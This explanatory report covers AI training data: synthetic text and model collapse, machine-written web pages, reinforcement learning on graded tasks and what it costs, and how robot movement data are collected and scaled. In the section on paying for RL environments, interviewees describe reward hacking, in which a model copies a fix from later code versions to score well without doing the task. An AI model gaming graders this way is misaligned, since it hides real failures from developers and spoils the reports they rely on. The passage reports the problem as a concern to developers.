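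| Generations | Replace | Replace with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. The error stays bounded, but it can still end up much higher than that of a model trained only on the original data.

The result depends on developers keeping all their original data and training on an ever larger collection. It also holds less well for some kinds of model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested image generators, accumulating data slowed the damage but didn't stop it. Later generators still varied the main features of faces but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so that experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but not what is lost when models first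 replace human writers.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing. Others mean any lasting disadvantage compared with human data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which making even 1% of the data synthetic caused collapse in this second sense. In much larger tests, Kang and colleagues found no such harm from one round of training on rephrased text, but text written from prompts often raised the loss, especially with small training sets. They didn't test what happens over several rounds, which matters more as developers use models trained on synthetic data to write the next training set.

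### How much synthetic text helps

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%, but this figure is rough because their detailed search tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

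The speed-up is probably smaller for a developer with good filters. The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from rewriting spam and clutter into readable prose. The advantage of synthetic text also seemed to shrink as models got larger.

Niklaus and colleagues used well-filtered text instead. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The rephrased pages took the form of mathematics problems, tables, tutorials, and questions and answers:

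| Share of synthetic text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 15.1 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 60% | 16.8 |
| 80% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 16.7 |

The first 10% of synthetic text gave about two-thirds of the total gain, and scores levelled off at about 60% synthetic text. The best ordinary web collection tested scored 13.8, so a fair estimate of the gain over good human text is 3 points rather than 5. Larger models benefited too. Rewriting half the training text as tables raised scores by 4.7 points for a model with 500 million parameters and by 5.2 points for one with 6.2 billion, compared with the same web text alone.

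Much of the gain may come from practice with the test format. In one comparison, adding rephrased mathematics problems raised the average score by 1.5 points over the best web collection, but about 0.9 of that came from a single reading-comprehension test, and scores on common-sense tests fell. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that matching the test format more closely is not the same as improving the data.

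This may also explain why Niklaus and colleagues found a higher optimal share of synthetic text than Kang and colleagues did. Niklaus and colleagues measured how well models answered questions. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text, and training on tables and worked problems doesn't help much with that.

The most direct evidence on data scarcity is from *BeyondWeb*, which trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. A model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5%, and one trained on 20 billion tokens without repeats scored 46.2%. A model trained once on the 10 billion tokens, along with rephrased versions of them, scored 49.2%, so rephrasing old text helped more than adding new text.

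The result may have depended on more than those 10 billion tokens of human writing. The rephrasing model had trained on vastly more text, and some of what it learned may have carried over into the rephrased text. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the result. The test is still informative for developers who have run short of new text, since they already have good rephrasing models.

Variety matters a lot in synthetic text. DatologyAI found that in longer training runs, text in a single style, such as questions and answers, helped early on and then stopped helping, while a mixture of styles kept improving the models. Niklaus and colleagues compared 10,000 mathematics problems from each of several rephrasing models. More than three-quarters of Qwen 3's problems opened with the same word. SmolLM2, an older and weaker model, produced far more varied problems but got only 57% of its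 equations right, compared with 79% for Qwen 3. Models trained on SmolLM2's problems still scored higher overall than those trained on Qwen 3's. Accuracy would presumably matter more if the tests were mainly about mathematics.

### Synthetic text in large training sets

Synthetic text is clearly common in large training sets, but developers of the largest models seldom say how much they use, so outsiders can't tell whether the share is 10% or 60%. *BeyondWeb* says the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported using rephrased text or benefiting from it, but gives no shares. Open projects disclose amounts, such as K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens and the 1.5 trillion in a high-quality part of Nvidia's public Nemotron-CC collection.

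Cost is unlikely to limit how much training data models can write. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens of rephrased text in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, producing 100 trillion tokens, about the amount of distinct usable text on the indexed web, would take 3 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2 (a guess), that is $6 million, which is little for a company training a leading model.

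Rephrasing could therefore delay the data shortage, but not for long if demand keeps growing at its past rate. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages in four formats. If the original and all four versions were each worth as much as fresh text, the supply would grow fivefold and last almost two years longer. The 2028 forecast already includes a gain from repeating data, and much of the gain from rephrasing would replace that gain rather than add to it. Nobody has shown how many versions of the same page remain useful at the scale of the whole web.

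Synthetic text is less useful for filling gaps in what the web covers. It can put the web's facts into formats that are rare there, such as conversations, which DatologyAI estimates make up less than 3% of web text. But if no page explains how to run a particular machine, a rephrasing model has nothing to rewrite, and a model asked to write a manual will make up the instructions.

### Machine-written text on the web

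Developers also collect synthetic text without meaning to, because people publish it on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI writing appeared in a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran AI-writing detectors on the pages, then corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI writing.

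They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before. If that pace continued, the share would reach half in late 2029. Some kinds of pages had far more than others:

| Pages | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
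|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |

These figures overstate how much of the web's text is machine-written, since a page counts even if a person wrote it and a model only edited it. They also describe Common Crawl before developers filter it. Developers who favour pages from universities, governments and well-known sites will collect less AI writing than the average suggests.

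Filters designed to remove bad writing may not remove AI writing, which is usually fluent. Even nonsense sometimes gets through. Some site owners use tools that trap AI crawlers in endless pages of randomly generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used open collection made from the Common Crawl archive, would keep 3.0% of the trap pages in that archive. One such page is in the released collection. FineWeb's language filter correctly classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

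AI writing on the web is unlikely to cause the collapse seen in experiments where each generation of data replaces the last. Developers still have their older crawls, including everything from before 2022, so their data accumulate. People also choose what to publish and often correct it first, a weak check that those experiments lacked. Discarding every page with any AI writing would remove about a quarter of the pages in a new crawl. If those pages held a similar share of the usable text, the shortage would arrive only about four months sooner.

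Old web crawls contain no human writing about anything that happened after developers collected them. To cover recent events, new products and changing slang, developers depend on a web where models write a growing share of the text. If those models have little information about a subject, the pages they generate won't add much.

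## Can practice replace human examples?

Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model learn from its own attempts at a task, so nobody has to show it a good answer. Developers have used RL most for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. RL could fill many gaps in human data if enough other tasks have easy, reliable checks, or if practice at checkable tasks also makes a model better at tasks without them.

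### How a model learns from its attempts

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe one training run step by step in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks to AI developers. They used 1,700 expert-written programming tasks to improve Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Most tasks start with a copy of a real program's code and a request for a change, such as a new feature. The model makes eight attempts, each on a fresh copy, reading files, running commands and editing code until it stops. A grading program then runs hidden tests of the new feature, along with tests of what worked before. Each attempt's score is the share of new-feature tests it passes, so passing 3 of 12 earns 0.25. If any of the old tests fails, the score is zero.

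The training program then compares the eight scores:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two attempts score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training program changes the parameters to make the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. A cap limits the size of each update. The whole run took about 13,800 attempts.

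People wrote the requests and the tests, but the model never saw a human solution. As a result, it learns very little from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Here, an attempt can run to 262,144 tokens and receive a single score, and the update rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the useless ones.

### Hard but possible tasks

If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With pass-or-fail scores, the chance of this is q^G + (1 − q)^G, where q is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts:

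| Chance of success per attempt | Groups that teach nothing, 8 attempts | Groups that teach nothing, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 98% | 85% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but only a 15% chance in eight. A developer can therefore use harder tasks by running more attempts, though this doesn't help if the model never succeeds. Partial credit, as in Surge AI's run, also helps, because the training program can rank attempts even when none of them fully succeeds.

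### Why board games needed no human data

AlphaGo first learned from human games, but in 2017 its developers published a version that learned Go by self-play alone, and AlphaZero then mastered chess the same way. AlphaZero found strategies that were new to human experts and changed how people play both games.

Games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are short and exact, so a computer can simulate them perfectly and start again as often as it likes. The rules also determine who has won, so grading takes almost no computation and is always correct. Self-play keeps the difficulty right because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Each side wins about half the time, whether they are beginners or champions. Even two programs that place stones at random will produce a winner, so learning can start without any prior skill.

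Language models need human text before they can practise, because pretraining on it gives them the occasional successes that RL can build on. A model that wrote random text would practically never pass a programming test. A model that fixes bugs also has no opponent that improves along with it, so someone has to keep supplying harder tasks.

### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that data from AI systems' own experience will eventually dwarf human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system in mathematics, programming or science, and that imitating people can't produce a theorem nobody has proved. In their view, learning from experience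 avoids both limits because a system's attempts improve as the system does.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

For less clearly defined tasks, Silver and Sutton want rewards based on real consequences, such as a user's heart rate for fitness advice or exam results for language teaching. A neural network could combine these signals to suit each user's goal, and the user's feedback could correct it. They think expert ratings limit what a system can learn, because it can't learn a better strategy that the expert doesn't recognise as better.

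The main objection is that the successes come from closed problems, where a proof checker or the rules of Go can judge the result exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems, but they expect systems that can operate computers and reason in language to do so. Even then, the kind of update described above needs more than a measurable outcome, because it compares several attempts at the same task. A student's exam result, for example, arrives months after the lessons and depends on much besides the tutor, and no tutor can teach the same student Spanish from scratch several times to compare the results.

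The prediction has attracted investment as well as criticism. Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) cites reports that the company raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

### Paying for places to practise

So far, language models have practised mainly in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with graded tasks. In an interview study for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments, nine of them on calls and nine in writing. Mathematics and programming came first, and demand was growing for office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records or making a pivot table in a copy of Excel. The study gives these rough prices:

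| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex programming task (rare) | $20,000 |
| Compute used to train on one task | $2,400 |

The compute figure is an estimate by Mechanize, which sells environments and benefits if buyers think good tasks are worth paying for. If it is right, training on a faulty $200 task wastes compute worth 12 times the task's price. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 1,700 tasks in Surge AI's run would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at those prices if all of it were spent on tasks.

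The people interviewed said the hardest part of growing was maintaining quality. One founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may have a language model write their tasks, and many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

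Their greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task. For example, if a code repository still contains later versions of the program, the model can copy the fix from them. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, since each update reinforces whatever scored well. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but one founder said that making a grader robust still took many rounds of checking.

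Programming tasks are easier to produce in bulk because developers can convert old work into new tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. Among other conditions, the pipeline kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and every test that had failed passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%. Other software creates tasks by planting bugs in working programs. In finance, medicine and law, developers hire professionals to write the tasks and say what counts as a good answer.

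Surge AI's run, from October 2026, is newer evidence of what a small set of expert tasks can achieve:

| Test | Number of tasks | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in existing programs) | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (adding features) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (harder command-line work) | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
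| SWE-Marathon (building complete systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 3, which mostly overlaps with Terminal-Bench 4. None of the training tasks came from these tests, and nothing in training resembled SWE-Marathon's projects. Experts estimated that some of those projects would take a person up to 400 hours. But the gain on SWE-Marathon was from one solved task to five, in a single run, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result.

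Mehta and colleagues think that the model learned to finish its work more than it learned about programming. Before RL, its median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything, but it defined two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After RL, it passed all 137. When asked to write a program that decompresses files, the trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could test its work.

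### Does practice carry over to other subjects?

All those tests involve programming or closely related computer work. If practice carried over much further, developers wouldn't need an environment for every occupation. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, only on mathematics. One copy practised with RL and earned rewards for correct final answers. Another learned by fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model. Their scores were:

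| Test | Original model | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Conversational questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Training models with RL on mathematics improved their performance on unrelated tasks, while training them to imitate solutions made them worse at several of those tasks. A likely reason is that RL reinforces text the model already tends to write. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's predictions much less than training on solutions did.

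Some of the improvement probably came from giving answers in the right form. The original model scored 10.0 on the conversational questions, while GPT-2 scored 55 in 2019. The scoring methods differ, but the original model had nine times GPT-2's parameters and far more training data, so it surely understood the passages better than its score suggests.

Other experiments have found less transfer, or even harm. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which RL on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced it on programming by 3.23%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured transfer between every pair of four subjects, using guaranteed minimum scores. Training on one subject raised the score on another in nine of twelve cases. Training on mathematics helped all the others,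 but training on database queries lowered the mathematics score by 4 points. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), which used a 4-billion-parameter model, training on other subjects interfered with mathematics and science more than with logic and puzzles.

Practice seems to transfer better when it covers a broad range of tasks. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that in single-step visual tasks, training on a broad set improved performance on other tasks, while training on a narrow set hurt it because the model learned a default strategy that was wrong elsewhere. In games with many turns, training improved performance on other games only to a limited extent and sometimes made it worse. That is discouraging for office work, which also takes many steps, but Surge AI's researchers report that in an earlier project, they trained a model on long office tasks with no programming, and its score on the programming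 benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

Transfer from RL is therefore real but uneven. It seems to consist largely of working habits useful in many jobs, such as checking results and meeting every requirement. A model that has learned to check its work still can't apply accounting rules it has never encountered.

### New abilities or greater reliability?

Practice would widen scope more if it added new abilities than if it only made existing ones more reliable. Researchers test which it does by giving a model many tries at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any try succeeds. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries almost always fails on a single try but has a 72% chance of solving it within 256.

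Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL-trained models did better than the models they started from when given one try, but worse when given hundreds (recounted in Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys*, 2026). The RL-trained models solved almost nothing that the originals couldn't. This suggests that RL makes a model settle on solutions it could already find, and makes its attempts less varied. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a tradeoff. In its mathematical model, when different strategies suit different problems, any update that improves the average single-try score must lower the chance of success on some problem.

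The result depends on how researchers run the test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that original models often write longer answers, so a tight length limit cuts off more of their answers and can create or hide the effect. Some reported differences are also tiny. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL doesn't expand a model's abilities after finding that success within 64 tries fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which would be one problem on a 30-problem test.

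Yang compared 20 published RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, using eight tries per problem. When answers had to be short, most of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within the limit. With enough room, the RL models were right more often on problems that both models could finish. Problems that only the RL model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang checked 144 physics problems that seemed solvable only by the RL model and confirmed just 3.5% of them. However, all the starting models had already learned to reason at length, which left less for RL to add.

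*AuXSpec* (2026) is a strong counterexample. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write precise, checkable descriptions of what a program should do. The trained model solved more problems than its starting model at every number of tries up to 256. With 256 tries, it solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model may have had a tiny chance of solving some of the 33, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would still fail all 256 tries 77% of the time.

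Whether RL adds abilities or only reliability matters less for long tasks than it seems, because a model that becomes more reliable at each step can, in practice, gain the ability to do the whole task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes new combinations possible by improving small steps a model can already do. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the success rate for each step to 90% raises the rate for the whole task to 35%.

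But if the model never gets one of the steps right, practice has nothing to reinforce. Yang tried to solve this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, while giving it the physical set-up it was missing. The model didn't clearly do better on new problems than it did with ordinary RL. The experiment was small, but it suggests that practice is a poor way to supply missing knowledge.

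### Tasks that resist practice

The method works badly when attempts can't be graded easily. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in subjects with checkable answers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. Even in programming, tests can confirm that code works but not that another engineer could easily maintain it. For an essay or a research plan, a developer can have a language model grade attempts against an expert's list of criteria, or train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Both approaches bring back human judgement, which Silver and Sutton worry will limit how good the model can become, and both give the model more opportunities to score well without doing good work.

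Checkable practice doesn't seem to make up for this. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model and levelled off when only an answer-checker provided the rewards. The models were small and gave single replies, so the result may not hold for longer work.

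Slow, expensive results are a problem even when the grader is reliable. Kourabi and Patel point out that a biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and that many take days, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little. Surge AI's run had 108 rounds of attempts. If each round had waited three days for laboratory results, the run would have taken nearly 11 months, and at $1,000 an experiment it would have cost almost $14 million. Developers can reward promising intermediate steps or test ideas in simulators first. Companies such as Periodic Labs and Medra are also building automated laboratories, which should help most in chemistry and biology, where a robot can repeat an experiment on fresh material.

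Other work can't be restarted from the same point. A manager can't reorganise the same department eight times and keep the best result, and a negotiator who offends a client can't erase the client's memory and try another opening. Developers can simulate the department or the client, but then the model learns to handle the simulation. To make the simulation realistic, they need records of how real departments and clients behave.

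## What has never been recorded?

Most work leaves behind a product, such as a report, a repaired engine or a clean kitchen, and hardly any trace of how the work was done. Some organisations keep detailed records but won't share them, and for many skills no records exist. Robotics is the clearest case, because the web contains very little data on how to move.

### Work that leaves only a result

Suppose an analyst spends two days building a spreadsheet to estimate what a chain of bakeries is worth. In the finished file, sales grow by 4% a year. The file doesn't show that the analyst started with the owner's forecast of 9%, compared it with the flour invoices, and found that much of the past growth came from two shops that have since closed. It also leaves out the separate forecast for each shop that the analyst tried and abandoned, and the hour spent finding why the balance sheet was off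 by $40,000. A model trained on thousands of such files can learn what a finished valuation looks like, but the files contain no examples of someone doubting a number or tracking down an error.

A developer can record the work as it happens, using software that saves images of the screen along with every click and keystroke. The model then learns to predict the analyst's next action from what is on the screen. The recording keeps the abandoned forecast and shows the analyst opening some invoices before changing 9% to 4%, but it doesn't include the reasons for the change. Developers can pay people to explain their decisions aloud as they work, though people often can't explain what they do by habit.

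At $100 an hour (a guess), a two-day recording would cost $1,600. One task in an RL environment can cost that much, but a model can attempt it thousands of times, so practice is usually better value when software can grade the result. Nobody can grade the bakery valuation reliably, because two good analysts might disagree about it.

Physical skills are even harder to put into words. Valori's *Filmare i propri gesti per addestrare i robot*, an Italian article on people who film themselves for robot developers, points out that explaining step by step how to cut a mango or tighten a bolt is almost impossible, but demonstrating it works well.

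### How much robot data there is

A robot's control model takes in camera images, joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and outputs the robot's next movements. Any web page can serve as a training example for a language model, because the model outputs text, but almost nothing on the web records movement in a form that a robot can copy. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, observes that robotics has no equivalent of the public stock of text. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

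Companies have larger private collections. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) reports that the collection used for π0, a well-known robot model, contains over 10,000 hours. The start-up Generalist collects data from people who wear recording devices while they work. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours in November 2025, and its *GEN-1* reports over half a million by April 2026. The chip company NVIDIA has a million hours of first-person video with hand and head tracking and has released a tenth of it, according to O’Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

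For a rough comparison with text, the table counts 30 tokens for each second, the same guess as for the web's stock of video:

| Training data | Hours | Rough equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 29 billion |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 54 billion |
| NVIDIA's full collection | 1 million | 108 billion |
| GPT-2 (text) | – | 10 billion |
| GPT-3 (text) | – | 300 billion |
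| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (text) | – | 33,000 billion |

By this measure, the largest collections are between GPT-2's and GPT-3's training sets in size. Matching DeepSeek's training set would require about 300 million hours of data. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, and at that rate it would need nearly 600 years to collect that much.

Collection is speeding up, however. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* reports that Build AI's open dataset of first-person video grew from 10,000 hours to a million in five months. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026).

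Nobody knows how much data is enough. Inc. Russia quotes a manager at Encord who thinks a household robot would need five times as much video as there is on YouTube. Encord supplies labelled data, so it would benefit if he were right. YouTube had an estimated 280,000 years of video at the end of 2025, so five times as much would be about 12 billion hours.

### Ways to get more

In remote operation, a person uses controls or a virtual reality headset to move a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. A model then learns to predict the movements from the images. The recordings suit the robot exactly because they come from it. But every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, and Potter reports that only a fraction of the data is useful. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, so they handle delicate objects clumsily.

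Portable devices record a worker's movements without a robot. The worker holds a copy of the robot's gripper or wears a glove or exoskeleton that forces the hand to move as the robot's would. Generalist says this gives faster and more fluid movements than remote operation. However, Chen writes in *Take Ten-Thousand*, an essay on the Chinese industry, that most of the devices are too rigid or heavy to record the full movement of human fingers.

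Filming people with a camera on their heads is cheaper still. The prices below are from 喻 (2026), in *具身数采隐性账本高昂*, a Chinese news report, converted at about 7 yuan to the dollar:

| Method | Cost per hour | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | $70 to $140 | Touch, quick and delicate movements |
| Portable devices | $14 to $29 | Free movement of all the fingers |
| First-person video | $6 to $7 at the cheapest | Force, touch, the robot's own movements |

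The price of raw video understates the cost of usable data. Cutting video into separate tasks and labelling them costs about as much again. An anonymous expert told Chen that an hour of raw footage costs around 100 yuan, but an hour of usable data costs 500 to 700. In The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, the head of a Singapore robotics company estimates that an hour of footage has five usable minutes or fewer. If so, at 100 yuan an hour for raw footage, a usable hour would cost at least 1,200 yuan ($170), more than the listed price of remote operation. Some footage is also cheap because the people who record it get little or no pay. Valori cites a *Guardian* investigation of six Indian factories, where workers wearing cameras received no pay for footage later sold to technology companies.

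Collectors don't always gather what developers need. 喻 explains that a data company makes more money by filming many hours of similar footage in one place, while developers want new tasks and surroundings. Quality is a problem even for simple jobs. When operators hesitated while demonstrating how to pick up parcels, the robot learned to stop halfway. The developers fixed this by having their fastest operator record a few hundred new examples.

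Simulation can train robots without human demonstrators, and it works well for walking. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, had a virtual copy of its robot practise walking millions of times, and the real robot could then walk. Handling objects is harder. A virtual robot that moves at random almost never hammers in a nail, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from. In a 2017 experiment described by Understanding AI, a simulated robot took 50 hours to learn hammering, even with points for partial progress. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours.

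Simulators also model friction imperfectly. The Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome such errors by varying the simulated settings. It generated 5,704 hours of demonstrations in 94,200 virtual settings, and a real robot trained on them managed several simple tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and liquids, which simulators don't reproduce well enough. Developers can still use simulation to supplement real data. NVIDIA trained its GR00T 1.7 model on about 8,000 simulated hours and 32,000 hours of robot and human data.

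In the long run, the cheapest source of robot data may be robots that customers pay to use, since they produce data as they work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot must already be useful before anyone will deploy it. Deployed robots will also produce little data on jobs they can't yet do, though even failed attempts show what happens when a robot moves in a certain way.

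### What more robot data buys

The most informative test so far is *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. Its model predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, then works out the movements needed to produce those views. AgiBot trained four versions on between 300 and 30,000 hours of labelled data and tested each on 100 short tasks, such as wiping, pouring and stacking, with ten attempts per task. The rooms, lighting and objects were all new to the models, which received no extra training for any task.

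| Hours of labelled data | Success on main robot | Success on second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The second robot supplied less than 2% of the data, so most of its improvement probably came from recordings of other machines. The comparison is imperfect because all four versions started from components that had already trained on tens of thousands of hours, and the versions with more data generally trained for longer. Still, the main robot improved in 19 of the 20 groups of skills.

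The robots succeeded more often at skills with more hours of training data. Excluding one very easy group, ten times as many hours went with about seven times the odds of success. If adding data to a skill had the same effect, ten times the data would raise a 10% success rate to 44%, and a hundred times would raise it to 84%. The experiment doesn't show that it would, since the skills with more data may also be easier. The robots failed all 240 attempts at working a zip, which had only 16.4 hours of data. Working a zip also takes a precise pinch and a steady pull, so the lack of data may not be the only cause.

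If the overall trend continued, reaching 90% success would take roughly 10 million hours at the rate of improvement between the last two versions, or 130 million at the average rate across all four. At $70 an hour, the lower figure would cost about $700 million, which the largest companies could afford. But this extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and 90% success on short tasks would still be too unreliable for much paid work.

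Generalist reports much higher success than AgiBot, but on a different test. It trained GEN-1 on recordings of people, then gave it about an hour of robot data for each task. On three tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without the earlier training. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 fell short on other tasks. GEN-1 shows that a robot can become reliable at a chosen job with little new data. AgiBot measured what its robots could do without preparation, which buyers of household robots will also want.

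Generalist also fitted a scaling law to its results:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement on a given set of tasks, D is the amount of earlier training data, and D_c and α are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. Unlike the formula for text, this one has no minimum error above zero. It can't hold indefinitely, because people do the same job in slightly different ways. A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a matching rise in success, although Generalist found that more data improved both.

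Total hours of training data are a poor guide to a robot's abilities. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that robots need largely separate kinds of data to cope with new surroundings and to move precisely. RT-2, an earlier robot model trained on both web and robot data, could follow unfamiliar instructions, but its physical skills stayed within what its robot data covered. *IronMind* (2026) adds that researchers often test robots on only a few tasks, which makes claims of general ability hard to compare.

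### Can video close the gap?

The 2024 estimates by Villalobos and colleagues for images and video total 1,650 trillion tokens, about three times their estimate for text on the indexed web. Their video estimate is probably too low.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes by sight. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens, more than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, hold about 132 trillion bytes. In his view, children learn how the world works mostly by watching and acting in it, and much of what they learn never appears in writing.

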